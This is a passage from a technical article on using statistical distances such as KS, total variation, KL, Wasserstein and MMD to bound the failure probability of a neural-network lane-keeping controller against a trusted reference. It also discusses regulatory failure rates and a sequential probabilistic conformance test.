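The engineer may choose η. Gibbs and Su use the same argument to relate the Wasserstein distance to another metric, and set η = √W. In the lane example, the trusted controller's margin is below η with probability η, so the bound is η + 0.01/η. The bound is smallest at η = 0.1 metres, where it is 0.20, while the true violation probability is 0.01.

Replacing the indicator with a ramp that is 1 on the unsafe set and falls linearly to 0 across the buffer gives a slightly better bound. The ramp's slope is 1/η, so its averages under the two distributions differ by at most W/η. Its average under the trusted controller is η/2, so the best choice of η lowers the bound to 0.14. When the reference density never exceeds C, the same argument gives a bound of √(2CW). *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) uses a similar step to turn a Wasserstein bound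 into a KS bound when one of the distributions is normal or exponential.

0.14 is the lowest bound that can be proved from the reference distribution and W alone. A controller could shift every run whose margin would have been below 0.14 metres to just outside the lane. Those runs move 0.07 metres on average and make up 14% of the total, so the Wasserstein distance is again 0.01 metres, but the car leaves its lane in 14% of runs.

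The bound is much more useful when the reference stays well away from the unsafe set. If the trusted car never came closer than half a metre to the lane edge, η could be 0.5 and a distance of 0.01 metres would give q ≤ 0.02. The inequality also holds for trajectories if the distance between two runs is their largest separation at any moment. How this distance grows or shrinks as the dynamics act on the state is a separate calculation.

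The Wasserstein distance supports a stronger safety statement when noise is added to both distributions. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) includes the result that, if the noise is sufficiently smooth, the total variation between the noisy distributions is at most a constant times the original Wasserstein distance, W. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation is at most about 0.4·W/σ. If W is 0.01 metres and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the probabilities of any event defined by the sensor readings differ by at most 4 percentage points. This bound applies only to the readings, and a car can be outside the lane while its sensor shows it inside.

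### The area between distribution functions

When the quantity being compared is a single number, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two distribution functions. In the lane example, this area is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 metres below zero and 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 metres above it, for a total of 0.01 metres.

To compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples of equal size, the engineer sorts both and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank. The five trusted margins from the KS calculation were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 metres, and the five neural-network margins were 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.12 metres.

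Engineers have long used this area to validate computer models against experiments. They call it the "area validation metric", which Ferson, Oberkampf and colleagues developed. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) identifies it as a special case of the Wasserstein distance. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses it to compare 43 simulated repair times for solar-power equipment with 43 real ones. The real times have two peaks and span two orders of magnitude, so a simulation could match their mean and variance and still fit poorly. The result is the average difference, in days, between simulated and real repair times of the same rank.

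Experiments often take place under different conditions, with only one or two measurements in each. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) describes how to pool them by replacing each measurement with the value of the model's distribution function at that point, a number between 0 and 1. If the model is right, these numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If every measurement falls below the model's median, the numbers all lie between 0 and 0.5, and when they are evenly spread there, the area between their distribution function and the uniform one is 0.25. The metric can therefore detect a consistent bias, but the paper lists the lack of a clear acceptance threshold as a disadvantage. For a safety margin, the buffer inequality can provide a threshold because it converts an area in metres into a limit on q.

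With few measurements, the wrong simulator can also have the smaller area. Suppose the real margin is uniform between 0 and 1 metre and the engineer has one recorded run. Averaged over the values that run could take, the area is 0.33 metres for a simulator with exactly the right distribution and 0.25 metres for one that always predicts 0.5 metres. The climate paper shows that this defect disappears as the number of measurements grows. Until then, a simulator can score better by understating the spread of the margins, and with it the frequency of failures.

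*Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) argues for using the Wasserstein distance to validate models of systems that change over time, and compares the output distributions at each moment. It requires the measure to be a metric, so the distance between two systems never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third. An engineer can then add the distance between a new controller and a simulator to the distance between the simulator and the real machine to get an upper bound on the distance between the controller and the real machine. Total variation and the KS distance also allow this, but the KL divergence does not.

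### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two outcomes are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)), which is 1 for identical outcomes and falls towards 0 once they are several widths s apart. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q,

MMD² = average of k(X, X′) + average of k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average of k(X, Y)

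If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. In the lane example, the MMD is about 0.012 with a kernel width of half a metre but only 0.002 with a width of 5 metres, because on the larger scale a car half a metre outside the lane is similar to one inside it. Dolin and colleagues recommend MMD for high-dimensional data but note that it needs an appropriate kernel.

The kernel also defines a class of smooth functions and gives each function h a size, ‖h‖, which is larger the more sharply h varies. The averages of h under P and Q differ by at most ‖h‖ × MMD. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's class is continuous, so the indicator of the unsafe set is not among them. As with the ramp, the engineer has to find a smooth function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and never negative. Then

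q ≤ (average of h under P) + ‖h‖ × MMD

Suppose the car can never be more than 1 metre outside the lane. A Gaussian bump of width half a metre, centred at −0.5 and scaled to reach 1 at both ends of the unsafe range, satisfies the conditions. Its size is 1.65, so the second term is only 0.02. But the bump also extends over safe margins, and its average under the trusted controller is 0.33, so the bound is about 0.34. A better-chosen function would lower the bound, but a sharper bump has a larger size.

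### How an error per step adds up

An engineer may be able to compare two closed loops one step at a time more easily than over whole runs. Suppose that from every state, the distributions of the next state under the two controllers have a total variation of at most δ, and that both systems start in the same way. Pair the runs so that they stay identical for as long as possible. If two paired runs have been identical so far, they remain so for another step with probability at least 1 − δ. After t steps, they are still identical with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, so

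TV(trajectories of t steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ ≤ δt

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the first inequality for the state at step t by tracking the overlap of the two distributions. They criticise the linear bound δt because it keeps adding errors after the distributions have run out of probability to disagree on. Their example of a pair of systems that attains the sharper bound has a direct reading for the lane. One car never leaves, and the other leaves with probability δ at each step and never returns. For δ = 0.0001:

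| Steps | Linear bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | no information | 0.993 |

The linear bound is accurate when it is small, which is the range that matters for safety. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves the bound for whole paths and uses it in a system that overrides a learning agent's risky actions. The system estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If the error at each step is at most ε/H, the error in the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most ε. To reach that accuracy, the agent must try each action in each state a number of times that grows with the square of H and roughly in proportion to the number of states.

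Both bounds require δ to hold in every state, including states that the recorded runs never visited. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) call the corresponding assumption for the KL divergence quite strong, and suggest that it may only be needed in the states relevant to safety. The linear bound still holds if δ limits only the average error at each step, taken over the states that one of the two systems visits.

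For small, steady differences, the KL divergence gives a tighter bound over a whole run than adding up the total variation at each step. Suppose that at each step, the neural controller's command puts the car 0.1 millimetres to the left of where the trusted controller would have put it, and gusts add a random displacement with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The total variation per step is about 0.004, so after 100 steps the linear bound is 0.40 and the sharper one is 0.33. The KL divergence per step is 0.00005. KL divergences add along a run, so the total is 0.005. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by 0.05, close to the true value of 0.04. The bound is this tight only if Pinsker's inequality is applied to the total. The 2024 paper applies it at every step and adds the results, which here would give 0.50.

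Total variation can stop being informative over unlimited time. In *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) compare two systems that produce one of two symbols at each step, one with equal probabilities and the other with slightly unequal ones. Suppose, similarly, that one car drifts left in 50% of steps and another in 51%. After 40,000 steps, counting the drifts tells the cars apart so reliably that the total variation is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the run continues, even if neither car ever leaves its lane. Daca and colleagues proved that no procedure based on simulated runs can estimate the total variation over unlimited time for all such systems, even with a known lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. They define a family of distances that take the largest difference in probability only over a chosen class of properties, and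 show that some of these distances can be estimated.

### Estimating the distances from data

The inequalities above need an upper limit on the true distance, which is hard to get from samples for total variation and the KL divergence. Two samples of continuous data almost never share a value, so the total variation between them is 1 even if they come from the same controller. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that this estimate does not converge to the true value. Sorting the data into boxes avoids the problem, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the distance, and it hides any difference within a box.

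The engineer can also train a classifier to guess which controller produced a run. If both are equally likely, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50.5% for the lane margins. A real classifier may be worse than the best, so its accuracy on new runs again gives only a lower bound on the distance. Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe similar limits for estimators of the KL divergence, where one converges, but possibly arbitrarily slowly, and another works in many dimensions but estimates a lower bound. These methods can show that two controllers differ, but not that they are close. Where the noise has a known form, as in the gust example, the engineer can instead calculate the divergence from a formula.

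The Wasserstein distance between two samples can be computed by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it converges to the true distance as the samples grow. In one dimension it converges quickly, but two samples of 1,000 runs from the trusted controller would still be about 0.014 metres apart, more than the true distance between the two controllers. In d dimensions, with d above 2, the error generally shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/d), where n is the number of runs. Halving the error takes 16 times as many runs for four variables, and 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many for a trajectory of 100 steps with four variables each.

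MMD has a formula that needs only averages of the kernel, and its error shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 runs on each side and a kernel width of half a metre, two samples from the trusted controller have a typical MMD of 0.02, which is still larger than the 0.012 caused by the fault. The distance that is easiest to estimate for whole trajectories is also the one with the weakest bound on the violation probability in the lane example:

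| Distance | General bound on q | Value in the lane example | Resulting bound (true q = 0.01) | Estimation in high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, on the margin | p + KS | 0.01 | 0.01 | Avoids the problem by using one number per run |
| Total variation | p + TV | 0.01 | 0.01 | Sample value does not converge for continuous data |
| KL(P‖Q) | p + √(KL/2), or the two-outcome inequality | 0.01005 | 0.071, or 0.01 | Very hard unless a formula is known |
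| KL(Q‖P) | The same, with P and Q exchanged in the two-outcome inequality | Infinite | None | Very hard unless a formula is known |
| Wasserstein | P(within η of the unsafe set) + W/η | 0.01 m | 0.20, or 0.14 with a ramp | Computable, but the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 m | Average of h under P + ‖h‖ × MMD | 0.012 | 0.34 with the bump above | Error shrinks like 1/√n, but the result depends on the kernel |

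## Why a small distance does not make a controller safe

If the trusted controller never fails, a KS distance of 0.01 between the margins limits the neural controller's violation probability to 1%. That bound is enough to show the neural controller is safe only if the application permits a 1% failure rate, and the permitted rate for aircraft and cars is far lower.

### Permitted failure rates

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies a failure condition on a large passenger aircraft as catastrophic if it would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) cites this figure as an example of what an aircraft with a neural-network controller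 has to meet. If each run lasts an hour, a violation probability of 0.01 is ten million times this limit.

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA adds that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also requires that no single failure have a catastrophic result, a requirement that a statistical distance does not address.

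For driverless vehicles, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of these rules in March 2026 but left the figure unchanged. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

These rates are per hour, whereas the distance applies to a single four-second run. A car completes 900 such runs in an hour, so a violation probability of 1% per run means nine lane departures an hour on average. Even if only one in a million departures were fatal, there would be 9 × 10⁻⁶ fatal departures per hour, 90 times the European figure.

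### Snapshots of the state

State distributions at single moments do not determine how many runs fail, as in the earlier example with ten moments, and the possible range widens with the length of the run. Here 1% of cars are outside the lane at each of 100 steps, and the state distributions can be identical in all three cases:

| Cars outside the lane at each step | Runs that break the rule |
|---|---|
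| The same 1% every time | 1% |
| Each car with probability 1%, independently at each step | 63% |
| A different 1% every time | 100% |

In the independent case, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) lists the standard inequalities. The probability that a run fails at some step is at least the largest single-step probability (Fréchet's bound) and at most the sum of all of them (Boole's bound). Here the bounds are 1% and 100%, and the first and last rows of the table attain them, so no further analysis of the snapshots can narrow the range. Engineers often assume that the steps are independent, which would overstate the risk 63-fold in the first row and understate it in the last.

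Which row is realistic depends on the source of the uncertainty. In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) compare a robot that crosses an area of falling debris with one that passes a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain. Independence is a fair model for the debris, because new pieces keep falling. The pillar stays in the same place for the whole run, so the robot doesn't face a new, independent risk at each check. Assuming independence there makes the calculated risk rise with the number of checks, even if the robot's motion is unchanged. With a 1% collision probability at each step, dividing the same run into 1,000 steps instead of 100 raises the calculated risk from 63% to 99.996%.

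Pairs of states contain some of the missing information. One of Patil and Tanaka's upper bounds takes Boole's sum and subtracts, for every two consecutive steps, the probability that the robot is in collision at both. This gives 1 − 99 × 0.01 = 0.01 in the first row of the table, which is exact, and 0.99 in the second, which is still well above the true value. An engineer who compares two controllers by consecutive pairs of states can therefore tell the first row from the second. In simulations of 100 planned robot paths, the bound differed from the true risk by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 41 for Boole's sum.

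### Faults in the reference

A controller that copies its reference data exactly also copies the faults in that data, and correcting them increases its distance from the data. Suppose engineers train a network on recordings of human drivers, 2% of whom roll through a stop sign, and the specification requires a full stop. A network that imitates the drivers perfectly has a distance of zero, while one that always stops has a total variation distance of at least 0.02 from the recordings. Choosing the network with the smaller distance would therefore select the one that sometimes violates the specification.

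The choice of reference also matters in regulation. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This requirement is one-sided, whereas a distance also penalises a car for driving better than the human.

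A competent driver is also a stricter reference than an average one. The European figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre points out that such data do not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform. Manufacturers must also take that performance into account where the information exists. A network that reproduced average driving exactly, including its accidents, could fall short of the standard of a competent and careful driver.

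Training data are also a weak reference because they specify the desired behaviour only at individual points. Clavière and colleagues explain that engineers can rarely write down a complete specification of what a neural network should do. They usually have a set of examples instead. A network can match every example and still give a dangerous command in a state between two of them.

### Harmless and fatal differences

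A statistical distance measures how much behaviour has changed, whether or not the change affects safety. The table compares three new controllers with the trusted lane-keeping controller, whose margins are uniform between 0 and 1 metre:

| Change under the new controller | KS distance | Runs outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs end outside the lane | 0.01 | 1% |
| Runs with a margin above 0.9 m have a margin of 0.5 m instead | 0.1 | None |
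| All margins are uniform between 0.5 m and 1 m | 0.5 | None |

The only controller that leaves the lane has the smallest distance, and the safest controller, which never comes within half a metre of the lane edge, has the largest. This happens partly because the KS distance uses the absolute value of the gap between the trusted controller's distribution function F and the new controller's G. The difference G(x) − F(x) is positive only where the new controller has more runs with small margins, so an engineer can use its largest value instead. This one-sided distance is 0 for the safest controller and 0.01 for the one that leaves the lane, but it is still 0.1 for the remaining controller, whose change is harmless.

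The same problem arises in research on self-driving cars. Developers often score a driving network by its displacement error, the distance between the path it plans and the path a human drove in the same recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared displacement error with how well eight methods drove a simulated car. The correlation was −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few methods. A composite score that accounts for safety had a correlation of 0.90 with driving quality. Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, because most methods scored close to the maximum on it.

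*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot, gives a more direct example. Among the variants it tested, longer imitation training produced the lowest displacement error in its family but also added the most runs that scored zero through the car's own fault. The final version was ahead of the human driver's timing in 31 of the 35 collisions for which that timing was known, by a median of 2.0 seconds, a lead that would usually be harmless on an empty road.

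Giving dangerous events more weight helps only partly. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for simulated traffic. The score combines comparisons of speeds, accelerations, distances to other objects and other quantities, typically with double weight on collisions and road departures. If two of ten measures count double, they make up a third of the total weight, so a closer match in speed can offset a worse match in collisions. The score also rewards simulated traffic for crashing as often as real traffic does, which is appropriate for a simulator but not for a controller.

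### Starts and disturbances outside the sample

Comparing sampled runs covers only the starts and disturbances that the engineer samples, weighted by how often they occur. Consider a network that loses control only if the car's starting position, heading and speed each fall in a particular twentieth of their allowed range. If the three are independent and uniform, one run in 8,000 starts this way, and a test of 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of missing the fault. If the controllers otherwise behave alike, even the exact KS distance is no more than 0.000125. But another driver who forces the car into that combination can make the network fail every time.

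*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that when a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions does well in random simulations, this does not guarantee that it will act safely in all scenarios. The paper's method divides the network's input space into small cells and analyses each cell as a whole, so it does not depend on a random simulation happening to include a dangerous input.

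Guarantees based on proofs have similar limits. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees hold only for a declared set of starting states, and that two methods described as robust can cover regions that do not overlap. If a proof or a sample of runs includes only starts near the centre of the lane, it does not cover a car that enters at an angle from a slip road.

A neural controller can also be compared with a reference without sampling. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) calculates a worst-case limit on the squared difference between the neural-controlled system and a reference model, added up over time. The limit allows for uncertainties such as time delays and unmodelled dynamics. It still has to be converted into a safety statement, because a small total can include a large, brief error. Over a four-second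 run, a total of 0.04 square-metre seconds permits a constant error of 0.1 metres or an error of 0.5 metres lasting 0.16 seconds. If the reference model stays in its lane with 0.2 metres to spare, the constant error is safe but the brief one may not be.

### Rare conditions

Averages over weather, traffic and time of day can hide a condition in which the controller always fails. Suppose there is fog on 0.5% of drives, the network leaves the lane on every foggy drive, and otherwise it behaves like a trusted controller that never fails. The KS distance between the two controllers is 0.005 over all drives and 1 over foggy drives. The gap between the overall distribution functions is the average of the gaps in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs, so a condition that makes up 0.5% of drives can add at most 0.005. In a valley with fog on 20% of drives, the same network would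 leave the lane on 20% of drives.

Differences between the two controllers can also cancel out across conditions. Suppose half the runs take place at night, and the trusted controller leaves the lane in 0.1% of daytime runs and 1.9% of nighttime runs. If the network's daytime margins are distributed like the trusted controller's nighttime margins, and vice versa, the overall distance is exactly zero. But the network leaves the lane in 1.9% of daytime runs, so a company that operates only in daylight would have 19 times as many failures after switching to it.

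Aviation and road regulators treat rare conditions differently. The FAA says manufacturers should usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions an aircraft is designed for, such as weather in which pilots must fly by instruments. On that principle, a car designed to drive in fog would have a failure probability of 1 in the example, not 0.005. The FAA accepts lower probabilities for some other environmental conditions.

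For driverless vehicles, the JRC describes a method that weights simulated scenarios by how often they occur. The JRC expects the remaining risk to lie in unusual, rare conditions, and warns that simply adding the risks can lead to wrong conclusions. Testing each condition separately avoids the problem in the fog example, but only for conditions the engineer has thought of.

### When a small distance is enough

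A small KS distance can still establish that a controller meets its permitted failure rate, provided that the engineer measures the distance on the specification's own safety margin and the reference fails less often than the specification permits. The bound is q ≤ p + KS, where p and q are the violation probabilities of the reference and the new controller. If the specification permits a violation probability of r, any KS distance up to r − p is small enough. The problem with snapshots doesn't arise, because the margin describes a whole run, and the bound includes the reference's own failures through p. This test may reject a controller for a harmless change, but it never accepts one that fails too often.

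With recorded runs, the engineer needs an allowance for sampling error. Let p̂ be the fraction of reference runs that failed, D the two-sample KS distance, and ε the DKW accuracy for the number of runs under the new controller. The fraction of those runs that failed is at most p̂ + D, by the definition of D. With 95% confidence, the true probability exceeds this fraction by no more than ε. Therefore

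q ≤ p̂ + D + ε

For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to leave its marked path in up to 5% of runs because a kerb then stops it harmlessly. The reference controller left the path in 0.5% of 10,000 runs, and D is 0.02 for 10,000 runs of the new controller. With ε = 0.014, the bound is 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.014 = 0.039, so the new controller meets the limit. If the reference had failed in 2% of runs, the same distance would give a bound of 0.054, which is too high to show that the new controller meets the limit.

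Sample size matters just as much. With 1,000 runs of each controller, even an exact copy of the reference has a distance D of about 0.037 in a typical experiment, and ε is 0.043. The bound is then 0.085, and the copy fails the check. The next table shows how many runs of each controller give an exact copy an even chance of passing, where the slack is now the permitted rate minus p̂:

| Slack | Runs of each controller |
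|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 64,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.4 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At one hour per run, a million cars would need about 73,000 years of continuous driving per controller to reach a slack of 10⁻⁷. The argument is therefore practical for specifications that tolerate failures in a few per cent of runs, usually because something else prevents harm, but not for the failure rates that regulators set.

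An engineer who has the new controller's runs can also count its failures directly. If the delivery robot left its path in 0.8% of the 10,000 runs, the direct bound is 0.008 + 0.014 = 0.022, while the distance gives 0.039. The direct bound is never larger, because D is at least the difference between the two observed failure fractions. The distance is more useful when a supplier reports D and the number of runs but not the runs. D then also covers stricter versions of the rule. If the robot must now stay at least 20 centimetres inside its path, the engineer replaces p̂ with the fraction of reference runs whose margin was below 20 centimetres.

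The bound still applies only to the mixture of starts, disturbances and conditions from which the runs came. Because an average can hide poor results in one condition, an engineer can repeat the check in each known condition. With ten weather conditions, a slack of 0.05 in each and 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, an exact copy needs about 3,400 runs of each controller per condition to have an even chance of passing in a given condition. That is 34,000 runs per controller, compared with 2,600 for the average over all weather.

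## Comparing two controllers by how often they meet a specification

Wang and colleagues start with a set of specifications and ask whether two systems meet each one about equally often. They call this property probabilistic conformance.

### From a family of specifications to a KS distance

Let Φ be a set of specifications in signal temporal logic and c a tolerance between 0 and 1. Two systems conform if, for every specification φ in Φ,

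|P₁(φ) − P₂(φ)| < c

where P₁(φ) and P₂(φ) are the probabilities that a run of the first and of the second system satisfies φ. The definition also applies to one system under two conditions. Wang and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emission-control software, which deliberately behaved differently in laboratory tests and on the road.

The set usually comes from one formula with a number left open. In the lane-keeping experiment, the formula is

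F[0,τ] (|e| < γ)

where e is the car's deviation from the centre of the lane and γ is a fixed threshold. The formula requires the deviation to fall below γ at some moment in the first τ seconds. Each value of τ gives a different specification, so there are infinitely many, and an engineer cannot test them one at a time.

The formula is monotone in τ, because a run that satisfies it with τ = 3 seconds also satisfies it with τ = 4 seconds. Let T be the first moment at which a run's deviation drops below γ. The run satisfies the formula if T ≤ τ, so the satisfaction probability is P(T ≤ τ), which is the distribution function of T. The largest difference in this probability between the two systems, over all values of τ, is the KS distance between their distributions of T, so the systems conform if that distance is below c. This argument would not work for a formula that required the car to be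 near the centre at exactly second τ, because a car can be near the centre at second 3 and away from it at second 4.

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to formulas with several open numbers, but monotonicity is not enough in that case. For example, suppose both τ and γ are open, and a car's deviation shrinks steadily to 0.4 metres after 1 second and 0.05 metres after 3 seconds. The car satisfies the formula for 1 second and 0.5 metres, and for 3 seconds and 0.1 metres, but not for 1 second and 0.1 metres. If the satisfaction probabilities formed a joint distribution function, the region between these values would have a probability of −1. The published experiments avoid this problem because they have only one open number.

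### The sequential test

The algorithm takes a tolerance c and a target confidence, such as 95%, and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of new runs of each system and record T for each run.
2. Compute the two-sample KS distance D from all the runs so far, n of one system and m of the other.
3. Compute z = |D − c| × √(nm/(n + m)) and the confidence level 1 − 2·exp(−2z²).
4. If the confidence level has reached the target, stop and answer "conform" if D < c and "do not conform" if D > c. Otherwise, return to the first step.

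The formula in the third step comes from the sampling error of D. If D is below c but the true distance is above c, the sampling error must be larger than c − D. For a fixed, large number of runs, the probability of an error that large is at most about 2·exp(−2z²). The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies when D is above c.

The number of runs needed depends on how far D is from the tolerance c. At 95% confidence, z must reach 1.358, which takes 2 × (1.358/|D − c|)² runs of each system. If c is 0.05 and the two samples do not overlap, D is 1 and about four runs of each system are enough. If D is only 0.04 from the tolerance, the test takes about 2,300 runs of each. Wang and colleagues assume that the true distance is not exactly c, because if it were, more runs would not help decide whether it is above or below c.

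### Networks that imitate a lane-keeping controller

The lane-keeping experiment compares a model predictive controller with neural networks trained to imitate it. The car drives at 15 metres per second in a simulation. Each run starts from random conditions, including a deviation of up to 1 metre from the centre of the lane, a sideways speed of up to 2 metres per second and a heading up to 45 degrees off. The networks differ in size, with 30, 45, 60 or 300 neurons per layer. At a target confidence of 95%, the two smallest gave these results:

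| Tolerance c | 30 neurons: D | Runs | Answer | 45 neurons: D | Runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 19 | Do not conform | 0.36 | 3,600 | Conform |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 13 | Do not conform | 0.42 | 250 | Do not conform |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | Do not conform | 0.35 | 120 | Do not conform |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 8 | Do not conform | 0.36 | 73 | Do not conform |

In a comparison of all four network sizes, D was 0.98 for 30 neurons, 0.31 for both 45 and 60, and 0.35 for 300. Wang and colleagues attribute the largest network's slightly worse result to overfitting, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training examples. But D for the 45-neuron network varied from 0.31 to 0.42 between tests, so a difference of 0.04 between networks is no evidence of overfitting.

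The paper also concludes that a sufficiently large network can replace the model predictive controller for settling time. The data support this only if one accepts a tolerance of 0.40, since the 45-neuron network fails at 0.25. A distance of 0.36 means that at some moment the shares of cars that have settled differ by 36 percentage points, for example 80% under one controller and 44% under the other.

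We could conclude little about safety here even from a distance of zero, because a car can leave its lane before it settles. The formula also doesn't require the car to stay near the centre once it gets there. A car that starts 0.8 metres to the left and drifts right at 2 metres per second reaches the centre after 0.4 seconds, which satisfies the formula even if the car then drifts off the other side of the lane. An engineer could require the deviation to stay below γ for two seconds, with F[0,τ] G[0,2] (|e| < γ), which is still monotone in τ. This would measure settling properly, but it would still allow the car to leave its lane before it settles.

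The method gave a much clearer result for two models of a Toyota engine. The detailed model includes the dynamics of the throttle and air intake, and the simplified one exists to make formal proofs feasible. Wang and colleagues compared how long each model takes to bring the air-fuel ratio within its working range when the engine speed fluctuates randomly around 1,600 revolutions per minute. D was 1.00 in all eight tests, which needed between 8 and 39 runs. This means that in each test, every sampled run of one model reached the range sooner than any run of the other. The simplified model's developers had said it represents the detailed one, but it was usually faster, so a start-up time proved for it would be too short for the detailed model.

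### A fixed-sample bound at a moving stopping point

The proof that the test reaches its stated confidence assumes that if the test stops at any given step, its answer is correct with at least the target probability. But the test stops as soon as D moves far enough from c, and random error can cause that as well as a real difference.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in most published algorithms for a related problem, in which a program samples a system with unknown transition probabilities until its estimate is precise enough. In the paper's example, the program stops exactly when its confidence interval excludes the true value. Although the interval is valid at every fixed sample size, random fluctuation will, with probability 1, eventually produce one that excludes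 the true value, so the final answer is always wrong.

The effect on the conformance test is milder but can still break the guarantee. Suppose the tolerance c is 0.1 and every run settles either quickly or slowly, with 45% settling quickly under one controller and just over 55% under the other. The true distance is just above c, so "conform" is the wrong answer. At any one sample size, the probability of this answer is only about 0.3%, because the confidence formula allows for errors along the whole distribution function and here only one point matters. But if the engineer checks after every pair of runs, a standard approximation for random walks gives a probability of about 9% that the test has stopped with the wrong answer by the millionth pair, which exceeds the promised limit of 5%. An error probability this high requires a true distance very close to c and a very long test. Kueffner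 and colleagues similarly could not find a case in which existing programs with a comparably cautious bound fail reliably.

The formula is also an approximation for large samples, and some of the tests stopped after only eight runs. This matters less, because Wei and Dudley's correction for small samples would raise a nominal 5% error only to 5.4% when the two distributions are the same.

Dividing the permitted error among the looks, as Budde and colleagues do, fixes the test. However, they halve the error allowance at each look, which relies on growing batches, and this algorithm's batches stay the same size. Kueffner and colleagues proved that if the looks are evenly spaced and each gets a fixed fraction of the previous look's allowance, the interval never narrows to zero. With batches of 100 runs per system and an allowance that halves each time, the test would never estimate D more accurately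 than to within 0.083, and it might never decide a case where D is closer to the tolerance than that. Making the allowance at the i-th look proportional to 1/i² avoids this.

*Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (Manole and Ramdas, 2021) derives a two-sample KS test that stays valid whenever the engineer stops testing, even if earlier results determine which system to run next. The method also works for the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy. For the KS distance, it is less precise than the time-uniform band of Howard and Ramdas. After 1,000 runs of one system, it bounds the distribution function to within 0.21 at best, compared with 0.086 for the band.

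### A safety margin as the open number

The same test can address safety if the engineer leaves a different number open. Take the four-second lane rule, G[0,4] (d ≥ 0), replace it with

G[0,4] (d ≥ r)

and leave r open. A run satisfies this formula if its smallest distance to the edge, which is its safety margin M, is at least r. The satisfaction probability is P(M ≥ r), which falls as r grows, and its largest difference between two controllers is the KS distance between their margins. Wang and colleagues used a formula of this kind for two models of a solar power plant, whose voltage deviation had to stay below an open threshold from 0.5 to 2 seconds. D was between 0.94 and 1.00, so those models did not conform either. They did not apply such a formula to the lane-keeping networks.

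This works for more complicated specifications too. The engineer rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to basic conditions, then replaces every condition μ ≥ 0 with μ ≥ r. Every minimum and maximum in the calculation of the margin falls by r, so the margin falls by r. To get a satisfaction probability from the margin at r = 0, *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) requires that a margin of exactly zero have probability zero, because a zero margin does not settle whether the run satisfied the formula.

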